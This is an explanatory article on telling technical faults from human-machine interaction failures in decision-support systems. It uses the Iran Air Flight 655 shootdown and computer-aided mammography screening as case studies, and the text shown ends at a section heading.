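# Diagnosing field failures of decision-support systems: human-machine interaction versus technical faults

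## Where a decision-support system can fail, and how causes are told apart

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use such systems to warn of infection, child-welfare offices use them to score reports of neglect, and warships use them to track and identify aircraft. The output may be a recommendation, a score, an alarm or a display of data. A field failure is a bad result in real use rather than in a test, such as a doctor treating a patient too late or a crew mistaking an airliner for a fighter. Investigators then have to work out whether the software gave the person bad information, the person misread good information, or the person gave the information too much or too little weight. The repair depends on the answer, because retraining staff will not update an old database, and a more accurate model will help little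 if staff have learned to dismiss its alarms.

### From data to action

Six stages lead from the facts to the outcome: the input data, the model's output, the display, the user's interpretation, the decision and the action. With a car navigation app, a failure at any of these stages can make the driver late.

- Input data: the map lacks a road closure from last week.
- Model output: the map is correct, but the routing program underestimates the traffic outside a school at three o'clock.
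- Display: the route is good, but the arrow for the turn appears only after the car has passed it.
- Interpretation: the arrow appears in time, and the driver takes it to mean the alley just before the right street.
- Decision: the driver understands the route, doubts it, and takes the usual road into a jam.
- Action: the driver means to leave a roundabout at the second exit and leaves at the third.

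Failures can also combine, which causes much of the difficulty in diagnosis. Suppose the map omits a road closure, and the driver goes past a "road closed" sign because the app still shows the road as open. Either a correct map or a more sceptical driver would have prevented the delay.

A technical fault is a failure in the data, the software or the model, and it is present no matter who uses the system. Model fit, meaning how well a model's outputs match the truth in the setting where people use it, can be poor without any bug. For example, a routing program tuned on one city may run exactly as its programmers intended in another and still be wrong most afternoons. An interaction failure lies in how information passes between system and user, or in how the user weighs it. A display problem can be either kind of failure. It is a technical fault if a bug puts the wrong number on the screen,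 and an interaction failure if the number is correct but appears in a form that people regularly misread.

### Trust, reliance and error

An investigator has to distinguish trust from reliance, though people often use "trust" for both. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on a system's advice. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic aid but have no time to switch it on, or may rely on an aid they doubt because their workload is too high to do anything else.

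Trust miscalibration is trust that is higher or lower than the system's reliability in the case at hand warrants. Lee and See call these two errors overtrust and distrust. They also note that trust can be too coarse, meaning that large differences in a system's capability produce only small differences in trust. A doctor whose trust in an alarm is about right on average may still trust it too much for a group of patients on whom it performs badly.

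One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, then ran aground. An investigator can observe that the crew relied on the system, since they did not intervene, but can only infer that they trusted it too much. That inference needs support from interviews or from what the officers did and didn't check.

Automation bias means following a system's wrong output (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). Alert fatigue means responding less to alerts after many have proved useless. When a person ignores a correct alert, this can look like carelessness, although the habit may have been sensible given the earlier alerts. In *Behind Human Error*, a review of research on accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues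 (1994) describe operators who learned to trick automation into silencing nuisance alarms, and interpret this as the operators' attempt to keep control of the equipment.

A use error is an error in using a device, without any presumption that the user is to blame. Medical-device standards bodies adopted the term because poor interface design directly causes many such errors. Legal responsibility for the error is a separate question.

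### The investigator's tests

Most inquiries start with replay, in which investigators re-run or re-read the recorded inputs and outputs to establish what the system computed and showed. If the values on the screen were correct at the moment of decision, investigators can rule out a technical fault in those values. If they were wrong, the person started from bad information but may also have misread it. A recording cannot show what anyone noticed, and Woods and colleagues call it a myth that people will grasp the significance of any data in front of them. In most critical incidents, they write, all the data that mattered in hindsight was available, but the people involved did not find and interpret the right piece at the right time. Investigators therefore also use process tracing to reconstruct which cues were available, which ones the person took in and what the person made of them.

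When replay reveals a wrong output, investigators can test whether bad data or the model caused it by entering the true values and rerunning the same version of the software. If the output is now correct, they can rule out the model as the source of that error. If it is still wrong, bad data cannot be the whole explanation.

The substitution test checks whether a failure can be explained by something peculiar to the person involved. Investigators ask whether other competent people, given the same information and conditions, would have done the same. If most would have, investigators turn to the design, the training or the workload. Woods and colleagues call this the neutral observer criterion and illustrate it with the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew apparently entered "33", intending a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode that took the entry as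 3,300 feet per minute. After the crash, people in the industry recalled that British Airways pilots had made a similar mistake and escaped after a ground-proximity warning, and that another airline had two such incidents on record. Because several crews had made this kind of mistake, a flaw peculiar to the Strasbourg crew is a poor explanation.

Checking whether the person followed the rulebook is an easier test but a weaker one, because a departure that prevents problems still counts as an error. In a simulator study that Woods and colleagues describe, the researchers planned a chain of failures that would follow from standard fuel management with a broken gauge. One flight engineer departed from the standard procedure as a precaution and avoided every problem they had prepared.

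Replay, recalculation and substitution can all work on a single accident. Two further tests need many cases with known right answers, so they are used mostly in field studies and experiments.

One way to tell the causes apart is to compare how the person alone, the system alone and the two together perform. If the system alone does badly on the cases, it is a poor fit for the setting, however people use it. If the system alone does well and the pair does worse, the loss comes from their interaction. In 1985, Woods argued in *Cognitive Technologies* that designers should judge the human and the machine as one joint system, and warned that the pair may do worse than the machine alone. Woods based this warning on mathematical models and an analysis of a hypothetical expert system, which showed that such a loss is possible but not how often it occurs.

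Woods also split the user's task of filtering bad advice into two parts, the ability to tell right advice from wrong and the threshold for accepting it. The threshold shifts with the stakes, so someone who expects severe consequences for wrongly overriding the computer will accept more of its mistakes. Of two users with the same acceptance rate, one may therefore need better evidence and the other different incentives.

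The last test changes the display while holding the model fixed. Since the advice is the same in both versions, any difference in decisions between comparable groups must come from how people received it. Woods describes some diagnostic programs that would suit this test. Their likelihood scores supported only a ranking, but the screen presented them as if the distances between them meant something, so a user might take a score of 80 as twice as likely as a score of 40. An experimenter could show one group the scores and another a plain ranked list. If the group with the list made better decisions, that would identify the display as a cause. If the groups did equally well, that would rule out only this change to the display, since another design might still help.

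### Why causes do not add up to 100%

Simple arithmetic shows why most failures of decision support cannot be divided into shares such as 70% human error and 30% software, though people like to hear such figures after a failure.

Suppose a system's advice is wrong in 10% of cases, people accept wrong advice 60% of the time, and they decide correctly in all other cases. In 1,000 cases, 100 pieces of advice are wrong and people accept 60 of them, so 60 decisions (6%) fail. Halving either the rate of wrong advice or the rate at which people accept it reduces the failures to 30, and eliminating either cause prevents them all. Both causes are necessary for every one of the 60 failures, so each accounts for 100% of them, and the "shares" add up to 200%.

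Epidemiologists have long faced this problem. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a sufficient cause as a set of component causes that together produce a disease. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with 35 cases of disease, 21 of which require both smoking and asbestos. Removing smoking alone would prevent 30 cases, and removing asbestos alone would prevent 25. These add up to 55, more than the total number of cases, because the 21 joint cases are counted twice.

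Rothman and Greenland add that the strength of one component depends on how common the components it acts with are. In the example above, a 60% acceptance rate produces 60 failures per 1,000 decisions. If the advice were wrong only 1% of the time, the same acceptance rate would produce 6. Automation bias could therefore do little harm in a hospital for years and then a great deal after a faulty software update, with no change in the staff.

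The arithmetic also assumes that the rate of wrong advice and the rate at which users accept it are independent, which may not be true. If the supplier halves the errors and users, noticing the improvement, begin to accept 80% of the remaining wrong advice, 4% of decisions fail instead of the 3% predicted by the simple calculation. An investigator can more usefully ask how many failures a specific change would prevent, including its effect on the other links. In controlled experiments, researchers can divide lost accuracy among its causes more formally because they know what each participant received.

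When an event has several necessary conditions, the one people call "the cause" depends on what they compare the event with. Woods and colleagues use the example of a fire. People blame a dropped cigarette rather than the oxygen in the room, but in a laboratory that deliberately excludes oxygen, they would blame an oxygen leak. Similarly, when a user accepts wrong advice, the software looks responsible if the case is compared with those in which the advice was right, but the user looks responsible if the comparison is with colleagues who rejected the same advice.

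### Hindsight and the verdict of human error

In many industries, investigators attribute about three-quarters of critical incidents to human error. Woods and colleagues doubt that this figure measures how many incidents human error causes. Someone is nearly always close to a bad outcome, and it is hard to trace causes back beyond that person. Operators also prevent so many failures that outsiders think the system is safe by design, so the rare failure looks like the operator's fault. Most importantly, investigators already know the outcome when they judge what happened.

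Knowing the outcome distorts judgement in two ways. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly. In a study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, which Woods and colleagues report, anaesthesiologists reviewed cases with identical care but different outcomes. They consistently rated the care as substandard when the outcome was bad and as acceptable when it was neutral. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was. In Baruch Fischhoff's experiments of the 1970s, people who had learned how an event ended rated that ending as more likely than others did, even when told to ignore what they knew.

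Telling reviewers about the bias did not remove it, but asking them to explain how other outcomes could have happened worked better. In the substitution test, the colleagues who serve as judges should therefore see the information in the order the user saw it and should not know the result.

Woods and colleagues accept that some actions are plainly mistaken, but argue that investigators who find "human error" should then ask why the action made sense at the time. They apply the same rule to "designer error", since designers also work under deadlines and with partial knowledge. An investigator who only moves the blame from a nurse to a programmer has not explained the failure any better.

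### Two ways of framing an accident

Classification schemes are meant to constrain investigators' verdicts by giving them a fixed set of categories. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) built one such scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. It sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The levels come from James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up.

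*A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) applied the scheme to 119 US airline accidents from 1990 to 1996, with 319 causal factors. A psychologist and a pilot coded the factors separately and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Skill-based errors, such as lapses of attention, were a factor in 60.5% of the accidents, decision errors in 28.6%, violations of rules in 26.9% and perceptual errors in 14.3%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because an accident can have several causes.

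The counts don't measure how often crews are at fault compared with machines, because the sample included only accidents in which the crew had played some part. The coders also could not add causes that the original investigators had missed. Only 16% of the accidents had a recorded supervisory or organisational cause, and Wiegmann and Shappell allow that investigators may rarely identify such causes even where they exist. In HFACS, the design of decision-support equipment falls under resource management, at the organisational level, where the study found just three accidents. If a confusing display contributed to an accident but the original report did not mention it, the accident appears in the table only as the pilot's error.

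In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson proposed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a systems method that aims to get beyond blame. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process and updates that model from feedback. Accidents can follow when the model no longer matches reality, even if every component worked as its designers intended. An analyst using STAMP looks for why the two diverged, such as missing, late or false feedback.

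*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) explains the method mainly through the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. During a restart, the operators raised the heat when it was already too high and did not respond to alarms, which makes them look responsible in hindsight. However, the control software was set up for normal running and gave them little help, the reactor had too few sensors to detect hot spots, and nobody had told them how fast the temperature was rising. They expected alarms during a start-up and believed, as the designers did, that the chemicals could not react with each other. An automatic protection system then closed the gas outlet, as designed, and pressure built up behind it.

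An analysis of this kind reveals causes that a category such as "decision error" would hide. However, it produces no counts and does not directly measure how much any single change would have helped. It also depends on evidence that investigators may never have collected. The official report on Moerdijk gave no reason for the decision to leave the operators without automated help during start-up, so Leveson could identify that decision as a cause but could not explain it.

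## Iran Air Flight 655: comparing the ship's recordings with what the crew reported

The investigators of Iran Air Flight 655 had better evidence than those at Moerdijk, because the ship that shot the airliner down had recorded what its computers tracked. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, fired two missiles at an Airbus A300 and killed all 290 people on board. Its crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them to attack. The recordings showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it.

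The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at long range but could not identify their type. The crew in the combat information center had to do that, using the altitude, speed, course and radio signals they read from their consoles and reported by voice to the officers around Captain Will Rogers.

### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

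The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), better known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. The United States was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. A year earlier, Iraq had attacked the American frigate *Stark* by mistake, and US forces now had intelligence warnings of an Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft.

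At 06:43 GMT the *Vincennes* began firing at Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detected it at once, 47 nautical miles away and heading towards the ship. Standing guidance required crews to label any aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". At about 06:50 an operator reported a signal that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s. In the same minute one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks.

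At 06:51 Rogers's air-warfare adviser told the regional commander that the ship intended to fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The crew repeatedly broadcast warnings on two distress frequencies and got no reply. Rogers did not fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the first missile struck 38 seconds later, 8 miles from the ship.

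### What the tapes recorded

Analysts at a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, extracted the aircraft's altitude, speed and identification signals from the ship's magnetic tapes, along with a record of many of the buttons operators pressed. The investigators then compared this data with the crew's testimony, minute by minute. The recorded and reported altitudes differed more as the aircraft came closer.

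| Distance from ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, then falling |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one operator), 7,700 feet (another) |
| 10 miles (launch) | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet and falling (one operator), 7,800 feet (another) |
| 8 miles (impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

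The figure of 7,800 feet came up repeatedly in testimony. Fogarty concluded that at least one operator was remembering the altitude the aircraft had fallen to 33 seconds after the missile hit. Some of the crew may therefore have remembered a real descent and placed it too early. That can't explain all of the testimony, since Rogers and his adviser both said they had heard reports of a descent before Rogers fired.

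The crew's reports of rising speed were correct. Flight 655 accelerated from 232 knots at 06:48 to 385 knots at launch, much as an airliner does while climbing. But the identification supervisor, the operator responsible for checking aircraft signals, recalled a speed of 445 knots at a time when the system recorded 380 knots.

The identification signal came from the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers coded radio queries. Military aircraft can reply in Mode II, and both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The ship's tapes recorded only a Mode III code, 6760, from Flight 655 throughout its flight, but the identification supervisor reported Mode II code 1100, which the navy linked to Iranian F-14s.

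That reading came from a separate unit on the console, which received replies from one area at a time. When an operator selected a moving aircraft, the reception area stayed in place until someone moved it by hand. The supervisor had selected Flight 655 as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the reception area stayed on Bandar Abbas. The unit could have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far. If so, the unit received a real signal and the operator attributed it to the wrong aircraft, which would make this an interaction failure.

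### What replay could and could not rule out

The tapes rule out a radar fault as the source of the false descent, because the ship's radar and the aircraft's own transponder independently showed a steady climb. In recordings of the ship's radio warnings at 06:51 and 06:52, operators read out altitudes of 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, all matching the system's data. At least some of the crew were therefore receiving correct, rising altitudes until the aircraft was about 20 miles away.

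The record is incomplete on the most important points. Analysts could not recover what Rogers and his air-warfare adviser had called up on their own consoles. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) pointed out that nobody had recorded the internal voice circuit that carried the reports of descent. Analysts could establish by replaying the data that the computers held the right altitude, but not who had looked at it.

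The USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, which allows a rough substitution test. Its captain, David Carlson, learned that the *Vincennes* had identified the aircraft as an F-14. The navy historian Cox writes in *The Fog of War* (2018) that Carlson saw a gradual climb, detected no fighter radar, got no reaction when the *Sides* pointed its missile radar at the aircraft, and judged it to be an airliner. The Fogarty report says only that he judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because its course would take it past his ship. Two of his operators recalled identifying it as a regular Iranian passenger flight, but the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing this.

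The comparison shows that a competent crew could read the aircraft correctly. It is weaker evidence of how another crew would have done in Rogers's place, because the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. Carlson kept his assessment to himself because, Cox writes, he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own. His trust in another ship's system thus removed a chance to correct the error.

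A closer comparison is between members of the *Vincennes* crew, who worked under the same pressure. One officer saw the aircraft slowly rising, jumped up and told Rogers that it was possibly a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Conditions in the room therefore did not force everyone into the same mistake. Yet four people believed the aircraft was descending. If they had reached that belief independently, it would be evidence against one person's lapse as the explanation, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the evidence and was not sure that they had.

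### Stress or a misread number

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously bend new information to fit it. The main source of the descent reports was the tactical information coordinator, who helped manage the ship's picture of nearby aircraft. He was certain the aircraft was an F-14. He also thought the officer in charge of the air-warfare consoles was weak, and he used every gap on the voice circuit to update his superiors, shouting by the end. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading the altitude from his console, which would have shown a steady climb.

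This explanation fits the evidence, but it is largely inferred from the mismatch it is supposed to explain. The specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and Fogarty wrote only that stress "may have played a major role".

He also offered two simpler possibilities. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which really was falling, and his listeners took it for altitude. Or the coordinator may have mixed up the two figures on his readout, which would explain why he remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Stress makes such a slip more likely, but so does a readout that lists range and altitude among about ten items.

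The air-warfare adviser had the same kind of readout in front of him and did not check it. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. On altitude, the crew's mistake was the opposite of automation bias, because the computer was right and the senior officers relied on what a colleague told them instead. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had used the system's data alone. With the identification signal, the crew made the more familiar mistake of accepting a machine's output that did not apply to the aircraft they were assessing.

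### Altitude displays and track numbers

Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on large screens, which could show an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its current altitude. Someone had to select the aircraft and read its altitude on a console. Rogers was using his own screen for the gunboats and normally left the console readouts to operators who were better trained to use them. Because of this design, nobody could see from the large screens that the report was wrong, although the design did not create the false report.

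A second display problem may have caused the discrepancy between the recordings and the crew's reports. Aegis gives each aircraft a four-digit track number, and ships share these numbers over a data link. The *Vincennes* first numbered Flight 655 as 4474, and the *Sides* numbered it 4131. The computers on the *Vincennes* matched the two tracks to one aircraft and kept 4131, as designed, but did not alert the operators to the change. Other ships then used 4474 for an American attack jet more than 100 miles away.

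Rogers told Dotterway that when the aircraft was about 20 miles away, he asked what 4474 was doing. Rogers said an operator typed in the old number and read out the details of the American jet, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

The tapes support part of this story. At 06:52 someone on the *Vincennes* selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 and 450 knots that two crew members later recalled, whereas Flight 655 was flying at about 360 knots at the time. Fogarty found that no track "crossover" had occurred, meaning that two aircraft had not carried the number 4131 at once. This doesn't contradict Rogers's claim that somebody looked up a number that no longer belonged to Flight 655.

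The explanation still has problems. No recording exists of Rogers's question or the answer, and the Fogarty report includes no recollection from the operator who selected the track. A single reading of 11,900 feet would not produce repeated reports of a falling altitude. The timing is also uncertain. Fogarty found that the altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45, by which time track 4474 had disappeared from the system. If the reports of a descent began between 25 and 20 miles, as another operator testified, the timing fits the explanation much better.

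Dotterway tried to settle the matter with statistics. Altitude and time had a correlation of +0.98 on the tapes but −0.49 in 18 recollections by the crew, who tended to remember the aircraft descending. The single reading for track 4474 was also an outlier among the recorded points. But the track's distance from the ship already showed that it was a different aircraft, and the analysis can't show that anyone reported its altitude as Flight 655's. The recollections also include the figure of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty dated to after the impact. It seems more reasonable to treat the track-number confusion as a plausible contributor than as established fact, as Cox does. Rogers himself called it one piece of the puzzle.

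### Missing data and missing checks

*A Contextual Data Quality Analysis for Credit Risk Management in Financial Institutions* reports that Fisher and Kingma (2001) analysed the incident and found data quality to be among its causes. This finding would conflict with the tapes if it referred to Aegis's record of Flight 655. It is true if "data" covers everything that reached Rogers, but an investigator could not use it to determine whether the console, the coordinator or the voice circuit introduced the error.

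The diagnosis is best supported for information from outside the ship. The crew had an airline schedule that listed Flight 655 for 06:20, and the identification supervisor checked it when the aircraft appeared at 06:47 but did not match the aircraft to the flight. The ship had only one radio for civilian frequencies, which the crew kept on the distress channel, so they could not also listen to air traffic controllers talking to the pilot. Fogarty concluded that navy ships in the Gulf lacked current information about airline flights. Filling this gap in the input data might have helped the crew identify the airliner even if they had misread its altitude.

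Dotterway emphasised the organisation more and argued that stress mattered less than the navy had thought. She thought the most significant failure was that the crew did not tell two aircraft apart, chiefly because the ship lacked negative feedback, meaning checks that correct an error before it spreads. Of her claims about the two aircraft and the missing checks, only the first depends on the track-number account.

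Before reaching the Gulf, Rogers had moved responsibility for the air picture from its usual position to the adviser beside him, and an inexperienced officer took over the usual post. The tapes show that this officer pressed the wrong buttons while preparing the missiles, and that a colleague requested a guidance radar more than 20 times before the officer completed the steps to authorise it. The adviser also had to handle radio reports to the regional commander. Crist concluded that the arrangement had removed a double check on the operators' reports, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen this. In the terms of Leveson's STAMP method, Rogers's model of the aircraft no longer matched reality, and no feedback reached him in time to correct it.

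Better displays would not have addressed why the ship was fighting under an airway. Rogers had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters, a detail the navy left out of the first public version of the report. Cox writes that some other officers believed Rogers's aggressive handling of the ship had created the situation in which he had to decide so quickly.

### Whether the false descent caused the shooting

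Crowe doubted that the reported descent was decisive in Rogers's decision to fire. He noted that the first report of descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before that decision, and that Rogers had by then had permission to fire for about two minutes. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and had not answered any warnings. At 13,000 feet it could still have attacked, whether it was climbing or descending. Crist, working from the same evidence, thought the last report of descent "may have been pivotal".

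Rogers already had permission to fire, but he had chosen not to use it at 20 miles and was still undecided, so what he heard next could have affected his decision. The coordinator's testimony is a bigger problem for Crist. The coordinator recalled no change in altitude until the aircraft was 11 miles away. On the tapes it was 12 miles away at 06:54:00 and 10 miles away at 06:54:19, so it passed 11 miles at about the moment Rogers turned the key, or just after. If the coordinator remembered the distance correctly, his reports came too late to affect the decision. However, Rogers listed the reported descent among his reasons for firing.

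Crowe's argument also has a weakness, because it considers each error separately. He argued that correcting any one of them (the F-14 label, the military signal or the reported descent) would still have left Rogers facing a possible attacker. With all three corrected, Rogers would have seen an unidentified aircraft climbing along an airway and sending an ordinary transponder code. Crowe could reply that an attacker might imitate an airliner, and Rogers might have fired anyway. But the errors may have been decisive in combination even if no single one was, and the inquiry could not re-run the decision with all of them corrected.

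### Recommendations for equipment that worked

Fogarty found that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". He also asked the navy to reconsider the large screens so that they could show altitude, and to find a way to make the identification unit follow the selected aircraft. After visiting a mock-up of the system, Crowe went further and recommended more work on fitting the displays to their users, including a label showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

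These recommendations are consistent with the finding if "functioned as designed" means only that nothing broke, since a display with no technical fault can still make an important fact hard to see. They would conflict with the finding if it meant that the equipment played no part in the error.

Fogarty wanted crews to train in airspace crowded with civilian flights, for instance by having some target drones fly like airliners. He also asked for a review of how the navy taught operators to use the identification unit, and for a study of stress on modern warships. These exercises address a gap, because the navy had designed its methods for identifying aircraft mainly for the open ocean. Teaching operators to move the listening area by hand is a weaker remedy than making it follow the aircraft automatically, because a busy operator can forget to move it.

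Crowe's simplest proposal was that a senior officer should confirm any important report that changes the assessment of the situation just before the captain fires. This would have helped under nearly every diagnosis, because one look at the right readout would have shown that the reported descent was false, whether the error came from stress, a misread figure or the wrong track number.

None of the published recommendations dealt with track numbers, because Fogarty had found no crossover. If Rogers's account is correct, the inquiry did nothing to protect other crews from looking up an old number and getting data on a different aircraft.

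## Computer prompts in breast screening: finding harm that no single case reveals

A missed breast cancer seldom leaves a discrepancy like the one on the *Vincennes*, where investigators could compare a false report with a recording. Suppose software marks nothing on a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), a radiologist examines the same image and sends the woman home, and a cancer appears a year later. Replay can establish that the mark was missing, but not whether the radiologist would have found the cancer without the software, because radiologists also miss cancers unaided. To learn that, researchers need many readings of the same images, with and without the software.

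A group at City University London studied this problem in the 2000s using an early kind of computer-aided detection (CAD) tool. These tools are now obsolete, but the group's method applies to any system whose harm appears only across many decisions.

### What a blank film told the reader

The City group studied the R2 ImageChecker, which US regulators approved in 1998. It digitised the X-ray films, searched them for suspicious patterns and put marks, called prompts, on a copy. The prompts were meant as reminders to look, not diagnoses. The readers (radiologists and other trained staff) were supposed to study the films first, check the prompts for anything they had overlooked, and then decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. According to the device's label, readers were not to dismiss a suspicious finding because the tool had failed to mark it.

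Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) report in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that earlier evaluations found the tool detected around 90% of cancers while producing about two prompts per woman. In the sets of films used in a large UK trial, only 23% to 41% of healthy women had films with no prompts.

A rough calculation shows that readers could learn more from a blank film than from a marked one. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and a tool marks 90% of the cancers and leaves 30% of healthy women's films blank. Before the prompts are considered, 1 woman in 125 has cancer. Among women with marked films, about 1 in 97 does, so a mark hardly changes the odds. Among women with blank films, about 1 in 370 does, even if all 8 missed cancers are in that group. A reader who found a blank film reassuring was therefore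 reasoning correctly on average, but would have been falsely reassured about those 8 women.

### How an average of zero can hide two effects

Paul Taylor and colleagues at University College London ran the UK trial to test whether the tool could help less qualified staff replace a radiologist as second reader. Fifty readers judged films from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart. The team found no significant change in sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled) or specificity (the share of healthy women not recalled). The simplest interpretation was that readers had ignored the prompts.

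Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, tested that interpretation by going back to the paper forms on which readers had marked each suspicious spot. They concentrated on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. An expert identified 82 cancerous features in these films, and the tool had correctly marked 48 of them. With prompts, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge those 48 features suspicious. For the other 34, they were 3.7 points less likely to do so. The average change is

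(48 × 2.0 − 34 × 3.7) / 82 = −0.4 points,

which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although both of the separate effects were significant. If the tool had correctly marked 70 of the 82 features and the two effects had stayed the same, the average would have been a gain of 1.2 points. The trial's verdict on the tool thus depended partly on which films the organisers had chosen. An average near zero can also mean that the tool moved risk from women with easily marked cancers to women with subtle ones.

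The forms also showed that in about 13.5% of recalls for these cancers, the reader had picked out the wrong spot. A trial that scores only the recall counts these as successes. There were 196 such recalls with prompts and 196 without, so they do not explain the opposing effects.

### Separating readers and cases

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) examined which readers the prompts helped and which they hindered in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without prompts, and each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A reader who recalls 80% of women with cancer and 20% of healthy women therefore scores 0.6. They then fitted two regression models for the chance that a given reader would recall a given cancer, one for readings with prompts and one for readings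 without. The difference between the two models' predictions is the estimated effect of the tool.

For the 44 weaker readers on the 45 easier cancers, sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points with prompts (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the 6 strongest readers on the 15 difficult cancers, it fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The gain still amounts to more decisions than the loss, roughly 32 extra correct recalls against 13 lost, because it applies to 1,980 readings and the loss to only 90.

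Without the tool, weaker readers found only 29% of the difficult cancers, compared with 40% for the strongest six, so they had fewer correct detections for it to disrupt. The tool did no better, correctly marking 4 of the 15. When it left a difficult cancer unmarked, it was most likely to mislead a reader who would otherwise have seen it.

The result for the strongest readers is less secure than its confidence interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the effects, and this group has only six people. They were also selected by their scores without prompts. Some probably had a lucky session, and lucky scores tend to fall on a second reading whatever the software does. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unimportant because ability and sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but the p-value was 0.08, which makes the argument weak.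 The 2008 analysis handled the problem better by measuring ability over both sessions, and it still found a loss among the top 10–20% of readers. However, both analyses use the same trial, and Taylor's team had reported no evidence that the tool affected able and less able readers differently. The evidence that prompts changed decisions in both directions is stronger than the evidence about which readers they harmed most.

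### Films chosen because the tool had failed

The trial contained few cancers that the tool had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 new cases that included many more of them. The tool had correctly marked 10 of the 30 cancers, marked only the wrong places on 11, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial judged the films with prompts and found only 52% of the cancers. This was so low that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same films without prompts, and they found 68%.

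| Films | Correct decisions with prompts | Correct decisions without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on film. Without them, the gap for unmarked cancers was still 54% against 33%.

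Some of that gap may come from differences between the readers rather than from the prompts, because the readers were not randomly assigned to groups. Those without prompts recalled more women both with and without cancer, which suggests that they were more cautious in general. They also did 9 points better on cancers that the tool had marked correctly. That difference was not significant, but wrong advice can't be the reason for it. If those 9 points reflect an existing difference between the groups, the missing prompts could account for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers.

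Taplin and colleagues (2006) found the same pattern in a study without this weakness, in which 19 radiologists read 341 sets of mammograms both with and without CAD. Patient Care reported that, for cancers that appeared within a year, sensitivity with prompts was almost unchanged for those CAD marked (82.7% without prompts, 83.1% with) but fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for those it did not mark.

### Why "over-reliance" is a poor diagnosis

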